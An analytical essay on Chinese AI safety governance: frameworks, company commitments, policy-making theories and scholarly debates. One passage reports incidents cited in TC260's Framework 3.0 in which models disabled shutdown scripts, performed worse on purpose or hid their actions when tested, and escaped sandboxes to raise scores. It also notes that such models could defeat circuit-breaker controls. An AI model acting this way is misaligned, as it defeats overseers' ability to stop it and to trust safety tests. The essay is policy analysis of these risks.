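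Even CnAISDA's role abroad may be shrinking. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China has promoted, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main channel for AI safety governance. The passage on international cooperation in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names that organization as a platform but does not mention CnAISDA.

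### What seventeen companies promised

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading AI developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with specific risk thresholds and to reduce the danger if a model crossed one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined at the Paris summit. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the organizers had approached Chinese companies before Seoul, and their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

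In December 2024 CAICT announced a domestic version, issued through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The Carnegie Endowment's *Crossroads* paper gives the number of companies that signed as sixteen, while its study of CnAISDA gives seventeen. Seventeen is probably right, because Singer and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had joined sixteen other Chinese companies. *Crossroads*, which came later, seems to have left DeepSeek out of its count.

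According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the signatories, who include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, promised to:

- set up teams for safety and risk management
- test their models rigorously
- protect data and secure their infrastructure
- be more transparent
- carry out safety research

Carnegie stresses that this closely resembles the Seoul pledge. But AGORA's summary lists no thresholds, and without them a company can test a model as promised and still release it whatever the result.

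There is little public evidence on whether the companies have kept their commitments. The commitments are a form of self-regulation, so a company that ignored them would risk some embarrassment and perhaps its good relations with CAICT, but not its permission to operate. Recent issues of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that also tests models, report that the model GLM-5.3 came out in stages, the makers of Kimi restricted its use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance created a safety department. These steps came in the autumn of 2026, nearly two years after the commitments, and the companies may have had other reasons for them.

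Concordia AI's own tests are less encouraging. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it found that its risk indices had risen severalfold. These results concern advanced models in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the seventeen signatories.

### Framework 2.0 and its countermeasures

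The AI Safety Governance Framework is no more binding than the companies' promises, but the people who wrote it are much closer to those who write binding rules. The CAC guided version 2.0, and two organizations under it, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, published it in September 2025. TC260 also wrote the test for chatbots. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgments list most of the influential technical institutes, along with universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

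The first version, from September 2024, already included the danger that AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from humans, according to China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024). Version 2.0 added a governance principle on preventing loss of control, which Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called a "major leap" in a commentary quoted by China Daily. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

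Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer describe only thin countermeasures for the three risks most relevant to the scientists' warnings.

| Danger | What the drafters feared | Proposed countermeasure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Terrorists could use AI to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles | Keep sensitive material out of the training data | A model that searches outside documents can find what its training left out |
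| Open models, which anyone can download and alter | Criminals could turn them into "malicious models", and defects could spread to products built on them | Assess more thoroughly how flaws spread | Developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it |
| Loss of control | Humans could lose the final say over what an AI system does | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations | The switch fails if the system can interfere with it |

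Sheehan and Singer call the answer on open models "unsatisfying", although they think it significant that an authoritative Chinese document acknowledged the danger at all. The weak answer has an economic reason. Many of China's best models are open, and *Crossroads* explains that provinces and companies can use them to build their own applications at a fraction of the cost of training a model. Limiting the release of open models would therefore obstruct the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.

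The framework could still matter if it turns into standards. Sheehan and Singer expect this to happen much faster in China than in the United States, and version 1.0 set a precedent. Four months after its release, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by September 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale.

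They also argue that the framework is meant mainly for Chinese readers, even though it has an official English translation. The CAC released it during its own cybersecurity week and took a different initiative to the United Nations a week later. This argument is fairly convincing, and a framework meant mainly for Chinese readers is better evidence of Chinese thinking than a speech to foreigners would be.

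Labelling was already a priority for the CAC, which had required labels on some synthetic content since 2019. The speed of the labelling standards therefore shows that the framework can help advance something the regulator already wants. It is a weak guide to what will happen to the passages on weapons or loss of control, subjects that no earlier Chinese regulation had covered in any detail.

### What changed in 2026

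TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the next cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 3.0 is much more specific about loss of control. According to its preface, AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed what they can foresee and control.

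One box in the text lists incidents reported by the industry. When told to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued their tasks. Others recognized they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of their isolated environments and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. The behaviour is also an argument against the emergency switch proposed a year earlier, since a model that can disable a shutdown script might also be able to disable a circuit breaker.

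The drafters' instructions are much milder than their examples and make promoting AI innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, the general principles call for active study of norms that could win broad agreement, which suggests that China has not yet settled on any. The text also includes a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped draft version 3.0, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

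TC260's work on standards has gone in the same direction, but slowly. At the first meeting of its AI safety working group, on March 31, 2026, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory asked members to anticipate risks from the most advanced systems. Four days later the committee published six priorities for the year, listed in AI Safety in China: grading of AI applications, assessment of how mature an organization's AI security is, companion chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents or guardrails could lead to tests for dangerous behaviour, but neither weapons nor loss of control is on the list by name.

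The work on agents is the most likely to lead to a requirement. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report that proposes eight standards, six of them within one or two years. Most of the report concerns data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These are modest versions of what the scientists have asked for.

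The committee's guidelines for AI emergencies mention the risks of advanced AI only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. The main text of the national standard for testing chatbots no longer includes an earlier instruction about long-term risks.

### Why the warnings have not become duties

Party ideology, the second layer of Carnegie's policy funnel, is compatible with rules against losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. China's leaders have talked about human control of AI since 2023, and officials can discuss the danger openly. Some other part of the policy process must therefore be holding the rules back.

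The most obvious gap is in the first layer, real-world events. Injuries to delivery riders had made delivery algorithms a national scandal before regulators wrote any rules for them. Concern about jobs followed a similar path. Sheehan describes fears of unemployment spreading from ordinary people to policy specialists and apparently to senior officials. The Party now also worries about the public's anxiety itself. When professors raised the risk of losing control of AI with the leaders, there was no comparable public anger behind them.

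A scandal outside China can lead to Chinese rules, as the American teenager's death did with the rules on companion chatbots. A report that a model disabled a shutdown script in a laboratory also often comes from abroad, but it has no victim, and readers have no reason to demand that the government protect their children from it.

Uncertainty about the sponsor was a better explanation in 2025 than it is now. CnAISDA still has no known ministry behind it, but it was never likely to write rules. The CAC, which does write them, has guided all three versions of the framework. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks. The CAC's experience is mostly in censoring content, so it may lack the specialists to judge such dangers, but it could still require tests and ask others to run them, much as it relied on the AIIA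 in 2019.

The economic cost depends on what the rule would require. Developers already test a chatbot with well over a thousand questions, so a few hundred more about pathogens and explosives would add little cost. Holding back a model that failed would cost much more, particularly if the developer had planned to let anyone download it. Requiring tests would therefore be easier for China's leaders than acting on the results, but a testing rule with no consequences would not satisfy the scientists.

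Regulators also face a technical difficulty that they did not face with delivery apps. They could tell Meituan to lengthen its deadlines because everyone understood what that meant. Nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test for loss of control, especially if models can detect a test and behave differently during it. This is a good reason for caution in regulating loss of control, but it does not explain the lack of required tests for weapons knowledge, since Chinese scientists have already built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

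The missing requirement on weapons knowledge is therefore the more revealing case, because it seems to reflect a lack of urgency. Methods exist, the test itself would be cheap, the CAC could enforce the requirement through its filing system, and no faction in the Party is known to want terrorists to have this knowledge.

A report by CAICT, summarized in AI Safety in China, supports this explanation. CAICT ranks AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control and self-awareness in very advanced AI a "medium-low" priority, because the harm would be very severe but seems unlikely in the near term. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, which are much less serious but already happen, rank higher. If officials reason this way, evidence that a catastrophe could happen soon would change their priorities. More warnings about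 how terrible it would be would do little, because officials already accept that.

CAICT is only one adviser, and version 3.0 suggests that some drafters at TC260 now take the near-term evidence more seriously. The government as a whole may be undecided. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the government had raised AI safety as an issue to think through but had not reached a view.

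A serious incident would probably do more than anything else to bring about new requirements for developers. Singer and colleagues expect that after one, attention could quickly shift from promoting innovation to managing risk. They also think Chinese leaders would worry more about danger from a Chinese model than from a foreign product that most citizens cannot use. An attempted attack with a pathogen designed with the help of a Chinese open model would be one example. The CAC could respond within months by adding questions and pass marks to its existing test, without waiting for the national AI law.

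The earlier cases give two reasons not to rely on this. The algorithm registry came five years after the Baidu scandal that first prompted a proposal for one, and alarm over the face-swapping app Zao led to a hasty rule that the CAC later had to improve. An incident would very likely prompt some response, but it might be a ban on whatever had just gone wrong.

A stronger economy would also help, if Singer and Sheehan's theory of a cycle between control and growth is correct. But a government that felt rich enough to tighten its rules would not necessarily start with catastrophic risks. In 2021, China started with news feeds and monopolies. Officials' belief that the danger is near is probably the most important condition, because it would also affect how much growth they were willing to give up.

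### Ideas that spread without a treaty

Singer and colleagues conclude from CnAISDA and the companies' commitments that countries can adopt safety ideas from abroad when those ideas serve their own interests, and that this may last longer than "rigid international frameworks". CnAISDA's founders took an idea from Britain and the United States and adapted it to Chinese politics, and the AIIA did the same with the Seoul pledge. Singer and colleagues advise foreigners to spend less effort on formal agreements and more on helping Chinese experts and institutions take up shared technical concerns for their own reasons. Many people who worry about AI have instead proposed treaties as the main way to reduce shared risks.

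The main reason for doubt is that both ideas seem to have lost their most demanding part when China adopted them. CnAISDA does not test models, although the British institute does, and the Chinese commitments apparently leave out the thresholds that the Seoul pledge requires. An idea that places no obligations on those who adopt it will spread more easily than a treaty that obliges governments to act, so the comparison is a little unfair to treaties.

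The two examples also depended on formal diplomacy more than the argument suggests. Governments organized the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and invited China to Bletchley despite considerable controversy. Without those meetings, Chinese experts would have had no foreign institutes to match and no international pledge to adapt. The examples are therefore a better argument for using both routes than for preferring one.

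### Sheehan's proposal for safety work in parallel

In July 2026 Sheehan proposed that the two governments use their new dialogue on AI to pursue what he calls "AI safety in parallel". He assumes that neither country will sign a binding agreement with real force for now. Each would make its own systems safer because it believed this was in its own interest, whatever the other did. They would share some information about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading a human operator.

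Some safety methods also make a model more capable, so sharing them could help a rival. Sheehan would share only those that improve safety far more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to have a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If technical exchanges seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

Both sides would have something to offer, since American researchers have more experience with the safety of advanced models and Chinese regulators have more experience with registering and testing models and updating technical standards as the technology changes. Sheehan does not want the United States to copy the Chinese rules, many of which conflict with free speech, but he thinks it could learn from the regulatory processes behind them.

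He also argues that the talks should not become a bargain in which China promises more safety in return for access to American chips, because a government that worked on safety only as a concession would do it badly. If Chinese officials want only that bargain, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

The proposal does not depend on trust, because when an official claims to take a danger seriously, a few hours of detailed questions will often show whether anyone in that government has worked on it. Sheehan thinks this knowledge could slow the race between the two countries, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none.

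Talks between the two governments in Geneva in May 2024 stalled, according to the *Crossroads* paper. The Americans brought some of their best technical experts, while the Chinese sent a delegation focused on foreign affairs. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, considers China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety "low". That is a stronger objection to a treaty than to Sheehan's plan, in which binding agreements are a bonus.

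A more serious problem is that greater openness helps only if what it reveals is reassuring. An honest Chinese official would currently have to say that developers must test their chatbots for subversion but not for resistance to shutdown. American leaders might take that as a reason to develop AI faster. Sheehan could reply that American leaders already assume the worst, so the truth would do little further damage, and that they would at least know which tests to ask about next. He concedes that working in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

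## How other China specialists have used and disputed the account

Other researchers often cite Sheehan, but mostly for facts about the rules. Few apply the policy funnel, and few scholars criticize it directly. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, makes the clearest direct challenge to Carnegie, but he disputes the meaning of *anquan* more than the funnel. Several other theories of Chinese politics conflict with parts of Carnegie's account, although they were not written in response to it.

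### What others take from Carnegie

In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang quote Sheehan's point that China was the first country with detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), which compares China with Britain, cites three of his works. These citations suggest that researchers trust Carnegie's descriptions, but citing the work does not test its explanation of where the rules come from.

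The newsletter Logogram uses Carnegie's model to explain why it studies the leading scientists Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. If policy does not all come down from Xi, what such scientists say may offer clues to it. Logogram adds that prominent people seldom contradict the Party and sometimes repeat a message that officials have told them to promote, but have considerable freedom while the leaders have no settled position. By that reasoning, the 2021 paper on AGI risks is better evidence of what its authors believed than anything scientists said after Xi endorsed human control of AI in 2023.

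Logogram also points to a route of influence that Carnegie says little about, in which scientists' speeches reach ordinary Chinese people who follow AI and so affect the public opinion that the Party has to deal with. This is plausible, though no public outcry has followed so far.

Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market* (2025), come closest to extending Carnegie's account. They share Sheehan's complaint that foreigners use Chinese AI rules as a "political prop", and they adopt his observation that Chinese regulators reuse old tools on new technologies. They argue that companies and ordinary people produce the rules together with the state. Their most useful example is Article 10 of the generative AI measures, which they say earlier studies had overlooked. The April 2023 draft told providers to keep all users from becoming addicted, while the final version protects only minors. Chen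 and Xu trace the clause to a system against video game addiction that began in 2005, which they argue China built because many parents wanted it.

In the funnel, the public usually matters when a sudden event angers people. Chen and Xu add to the model by describing a steady demand that lasted for almost twenty years. Their evidence that parents caused the rules is weaker, because parents can welcome a rule they had no part in making. Chen and Xu also chose subjects on which the Party and much of the public agree, and say that politically sensitive ones need separate study. The change to Article 10 looks more like a concession to companies than to parents. The change did not settle the matter, since the CAC's 2025 draft on companion chatbots again required reminders for users to take a break.

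Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction treat Carnegie's findings as grounds for hope. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that shares this fear, lists CnAISDA among the signs that China wants to cooperate on AI. It cites Carnegie's study for the names of the association's leaders but omits the study's finding that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or research team. It also gives the founding date as June 2025, which is when Carnegie published the study, four months after CnAISDA's launch.

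Carnegie and MIRI also draw different lessons from CnAISDA. Writing for Carnegie, Singer and colleagues call it a "significant victory" for the Chinese thinkers who had long warned of catastrophe, but they present it as an alternative to relying on treaties. MIRI uses it as evidence that China is willing to take part in global governance. Both could be right, but an association set up largely to represent China abroad is weak evidence of what the government would accept in a binding agreement.

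Two entries in the memo are relevant to how the scientists' warnings reached officials. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi warned the Council about extinction that same month, apparently at the same meeting. Zhang therefore probably heard a Chinese scientist's warning in person three months before Xi introduced his Global AI Governance Initiative. But Zhang must have prepared his speech beforehand, so the meeting cannot explain what he said, and there is no evidence that the two men had discussed it.

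### Colville and the meaning of *anquan*

Writing for the China Media Project in 2025, Colville disputes Singer's interpretation of the safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about safeguards against catastrophic risks, and "a surprising consensus" among leading developers. Colville argues that *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in China refers first to the Party's political security. He bases this on the national standard that developers use to test chatbots before release.

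Colville's first piece of evidence is the standard's list of contributors, which includes ten of the seventeen companies and two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He concludes that the standard is probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by *anquan* in their commitments.

This inference is weak because a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to help write the CAC's test, whatever it thinks about other dangers. The same company could sign a separate promise because it worries about accidents or wants respect abroad. The two scientists' participation is more interesting because it shows that people who work on international AI safety helped write a Chinese standard, as one would expect from Carnegie's model. But the standard's list of 31 risks does not include loss of control.

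Colville's second piece of evidence is a set of sample test questions. They are not part of the standard, but a key body in its drafting helped create them, and their publishers marketed them as a supplement to it. In the questions, advocacy of human rights is a possible threat to state power, Taiwan's democratization is "undermining national unity", and academic research or public art can count as a form of "terrorism and extremism". These examples matter because the standard's headings sound much more ordinary. A foreign reader who saw only the heading on terrorism would probably think of violent attacks.

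Colville also tested three Chinese models. When he asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted government initiatives. In response to another question, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process". Colville reached the DeepSeek model through an outside provider, so its slant probably came from the model rather than a filter in DeepSeek's app.

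A few questions are enough to show that the political controls work. To show that politics comes first, Colville would also have had to test whether the same models refuse to help with a biological weapon.

Carnegie had already conceded much of Colville's case. In 2023 Sheehan named information control as a central goal of all three regulations, and in July 2025 Singer and Sheehan reported that the CAC's audits of models focused on politically sensitive questions. Colville and Carnegie mainly disagree about which documents reveal China's priorities. Colville is right about the binding rules and the test that supports them, which cover subversion at length but don't specifically address losing control of AI. Carnegie has the better case about what Chinese experts discuss and what non-binding documents now include. Framework 3.0, a voluntary document published more than a year after Colville's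 article, gives examples of models that disabled shutdown scripts. Its contents are hard to explain as censorship under another name.

Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) supports Colville's view of the binding rules without discussing Carnegie. She describes information control as a "core design requirement" for Chinese AI and follows its effects abroad. Developers in Uganda, for example, adapted one of Alibaba's models into a chatbot for local languages. The China Media Project found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Sheehan had cited this kind of spillover as a reason for taking Chinese rules seriously.

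Wang and Sheehan also read Xi's 2023 initiative differently. Wang draws attention to its sentence on human control, while Sheehan emphasizes its demand that companies obey the laws of each country where they operate. Both passages are in the text, so neither reading alone can show what the government cared about most.

### Bargaining between agencies

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out the theory later known as fragmented authoritarianism in their 1988 book *Policy Making in China*. They had studied large energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam. They argued that ministries and provinces share authority below the top leaders, and that many have equal rank and cannot give one another orders. An agency that wants a new policy has to bargain for the others' support, so change is slow and the result is often a compromise.

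Andrew Mertha updated the theory in 2009 by studying disputes over dams in southwestern China. He found that journalists, activists and officials who were not usually involved could join the bargaining, especially if they described the problem in a way that won them allies inside the state. Carnegie's account is very similar, and the *Renwu* article on delivery riders closely resembles Mertha's cases.

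The two theories still lead to different expectations. In Carnegie's funnel, people outside the agencies supply many of the ideas, and the agencies choose among them. If agency interests come first, new clauses should match what the participating agencies want, whether or not any scholar or journalist proposed them. The recommendation rules mostly fit this second theory, because the article on competition suited the market regulator, SAMR, and the clause on riders followed the labour ministry's list. But the labour ministry never signed the rules, so its influence did not depend on a bargain over signatures. The theory also doesn't explain the higher maximum fine, since bargaining could have raised or lowered it.

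The generative AI measures are a better case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* analyzed the April 2023 draft and predicted that other agencies would play a significant role alongside the CAC. Six of them signed the final version. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang (2024) cites Lieberthal and Oksenberg and thinks the final text was a compromise after intense negotiations. She points out that Article 16 requires each agency to manage generative AI within its own field, which leaves the boundaries between them unclear.

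Zhang also noticed that the final version adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to its legal bases, which looks like the influence of the science ministry, MOST. MOST is mainly responsible for that law and was one of the new signatories. The addition suggests that MOST gained some recognition. Sheehan looks for this kind of clue, and the inference has the same weakness as his about SAMR.

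The theory of fragmented authoritarianism also covers local governments, which Carnegie's study of national rules leaves out. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments rely more on financial support than on coercive commands to bring AI companies into line with the central government's goals. A city that has invested in an AI company has a reason to help it through the CAC's filing process, so the same national rule may be easier to satisfy in some places than in others. The funnel doesn't cover these differences because it ends when the agencies issue the rule. The one-to-one help with filings from Beijing's city government fits this expectation, but a proper test would compare approval times across cities.

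### A regulator inside the Party

Fragmented authoritarianism assumes that agencies of similar rank have to bargain, but the CAC is not an ordinary ministry. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, examined its status in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published eleven months before Sheehan's main paper. The CAC issues rules like a government agency under one name and is the office of the Party's cyberspace commission under another. Since 2018 the State Council has listed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. Colville places it directly under the Central Propaganda Department, which is slightly wrong, although the CAC's director when Horsley wrote was also a deputy head of that department.

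The CAC's status gives it unusual freedom. Horsley found that, unlike most government agencies, it did not publish its budget, its internal structure or an annual plan for new rules. It was not clear whether anyone could sue it. In 2019 a court held that people could not sue the CAC's counterpart in Harbin, but the Shanghai counterpart appeared as a defendant the next year.

The CAC's rivals also sit on the commission it serves. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the commission, which Xi then chaired, includes the heads of all the important Party and state bodies. A ministry that refuses to cooperate with the CAC may therefore have to explain itself to people far above the CAC's director.

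Horsley's main example is the ride-hailing company DiDi. In July 2021 the CAC began a security review of DiDi two days after the company sold shares in New York, although existing rules did not seem to cover such a sale. Eight days later the CAC proposed a rule that covered such sales. It fined DiDi $1.2 billion the following year and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

If the CAC normally works this way, its practice should often go further than its published rules. Officials turned filing into approval under the generative AI measures, which is good evidence that it does. Reverse engineering could not have found the origin of this change, because there was no clause to trace. Carnegie learned of it by studying how officials applied the measures.

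The evidence from the recommendation rules is less clear. Horsley thought the CAC had firm authority to make rules on its own in only two areas, online content and sending data abroad. The recommendation rules also deal with pay, prices and competition, so the CAC may have needed other agencies' legal powers as well as their political support. But it left out the labour ministry, which had the most obvious authority over pay.

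The CAC rewrote its strict draft of April 2023, even though it is a Party body that companies could not easily challenge in court. Horsley's analysis explains why companies had to persuade the CAC, but not why they succeeded. One reason may be that the agency, despite its great political power, was overstretched and needed outsiders to tell it what a language model can do. Bloomberg Law's *Xi's Competing Priorities Strain China's Powerful Tech Regulator* (2024) reported that the agency's growing list of duties seemed to have overwhelmed some of its officials.

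Horsley had earlier argued, in *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (2019), that the Party maintains a dual legal system, in which increasingly sophisticated laws protect most people but the Party deals outside the law with those it considers dangerous. This theory predicts that AI rules will protect people in ordinary disputes with companies but not in conflicts with the state. The delivery riders' experience showed that the recommendation rules fit this pattern well. Sheehan reached much the same conclusion about the rules, but Horsley's theory explains why they would work this way.

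### Zhang's pyramid

Angela Zhang developed her own theory in her book *High Wire* (2024) to explain China's treatment of its technology companies. She described it to Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, as a pyramid with the top leaders above the regulators, companies and the public. Regulators depend on the leaders' approval, so they do very little while the leaders support an industry or seem undecided, and then too much once the leaders clearly want action. This makes policy volatile. Policy is also fragile, because bad news reaches the top late or distorted, and the leaders often correct a mistake only after it has done serious damage.

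The damage can be severe. On Christmas Eve 2020, the market regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba. The company's shares fell by more than 13 percent the next trading day, wiping out over $100 billion. When the fine came four months later, the shares rose by 7 percent because investors were relieved that it was not worse.

Zhang's swings resemble the cycle of control and growth that Singer and Sheehan describe, though the original funnel includes no such swings. Singer and Sheehan attribute the cycle to the leaders' confidence, while Zhang thinks the structure of the state makes regulators overreact in either direction.

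The recommendation rules came out during the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, and their breadth and the larger fine fit Zhang's theory. In an excerpt from her book, Zhang quotes the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, who suggested that the crackdown gave officials a chance "to demonstrate their loyalty and competence". On that reading, the agencies might have added protection for workers even if *Renwu* had never published its article. The theory does not explain why they targeted delivery algorithms in particular.

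The history of the rules also fits Zhang's pyramid model badly, both before and after the crackdown. Officials had suspended Toutiao's channels in 2017, when Zhang says the state was generally lenient towards technology companies, though she acknowledges that online speech was always an exception. After the crackdown ended, policy eased for investors but apparently not for this regulation. The recommendation rules stayed in force, and the labour authorities asked platforms for more in 2024 and 2026.

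Zhang's theory correctly predicts the direction of the generative AI measures but not their timing. She writes that policy signals on AI were conflicting before the measures came out. Under her theory, regulators should then have held back, but the CAC published an exceptionally strict draft. The leaders should also have been slow to discover the mistake, yet the CAC approved a much softer text within six weeks, before the strict rules had applied to anyone. Perhaps the crackdown had already taught the leaders how much harm such mistakes do. Still, the quick correction suggests that companies and scholars could get bad news to the regulator faster than Zhang's theory implies, as Carnegie's account would predict.

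Zhang's 2024 article offers a second interpretation, that the measures gave the Chinese public little protection and served mainly as a signal. In her view, they showed investors that the supporters of growth had won, and they discouraged agencies and courts from being strict. She thinks the government has little will to regulate AI harshly because it is also the industry's investor, supplier and customer. The funnel mostly describes companies as outsiders who lobby the state, so it leaves out the state's financial interest in them.

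The measures probably did send that signal, but they also made some developers wait months for approval. Zhang herself calls the security assessment a licensing requirement and says no other country had one, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the regulation is mostly encouragement.

In June 2024 she predicted that Chinese AI rules would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". Her forecast has held for weapons knowledge and loss of control, where developers still face no required tests. It has held less well for consumer products. The 2025 labelling rules came without any disaster, and the companion chatbot rules were partly a response to deaths in the United States, so harm in another country may be enough to prompt Chinese regulation.

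### Centralization under Xi

Some researchers see much less room for outside influence than Carnegie does. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as the product of centralized planning, not public deliberation. This contradicts Carnegie's funnel quite directly, but the study relies on policy documents, which usually present decisions as the leadership's own. Its authors acknowledge that they do not know how ideas reach policymakers and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved. Sheehan had already interviewed people involved in the recommendation and deep synthesis rules.

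Jamestown Foundation (2025) also stresses direction from the top, but it interprets the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI very differently from Carnegie. Sheehan cites the session as evidence that a scientist, Gao Wen, could speak directly to the leaders. Jamestown says Xi used it to put the national AI plan into effect and to present scientific breakthroughs as a source of national power. The session could have served both purposes. But Jamestown also reports that local governments began writing AGI into their development plans as a goal in 2020, the year before Gao and his co-authors warned that it might escape control.

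Adam Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, makes the most careful case for centralization. He thinks fragmented authoritarianism described China well while companies could still buy foreign technology and local governments competed to develop AI. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Beijing began to treat AI as a matter of national security and took more control. Bartley dates this change to 2022 and says it has left the provinces less room for "policy entrepreneurship" and put more pressure on private companies to follow the Party's priorities. He adds that local governments and companies still pursue their own interests, so China has not become a single coordinated actor.

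Bartley does not discuss the funnel. The only work by Sheehan he cites is a 2018 essay on how local governments carried out the national AI plan, written before Sheehan joined the debate over AI rules. Bartley's evidence comes mainly from chips, data centres and local investment, and a government could centralize its spending on chips while still asking lawyers and companies how to regulate chatbots.

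Outsiders seem to have had more influence on the generative AI measures of 2023 than on the recommendation rules of 2021. Companies and scholars won large concessions in 2023, whereas the 2021 rules changed only modestly after the public draft. If his argument extended to regulation, the reverse should have happened. Centralization may explain the concessions, because leaders who saw AI as vital to competition with the United States had a strong reason to want lighter rules for developers.

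Qiaochu Zhang (2025), in *Different fields, different appropriateness?*, also disputes the idea that China has a single position set from above. She studies how a state forms its view of AI governance before presenting it abroad, and describes the process as pluralistic. Her argument parallels Carnegie's "world of ideas", but she developed it independently, from sociological theory instead of the text of regulations.
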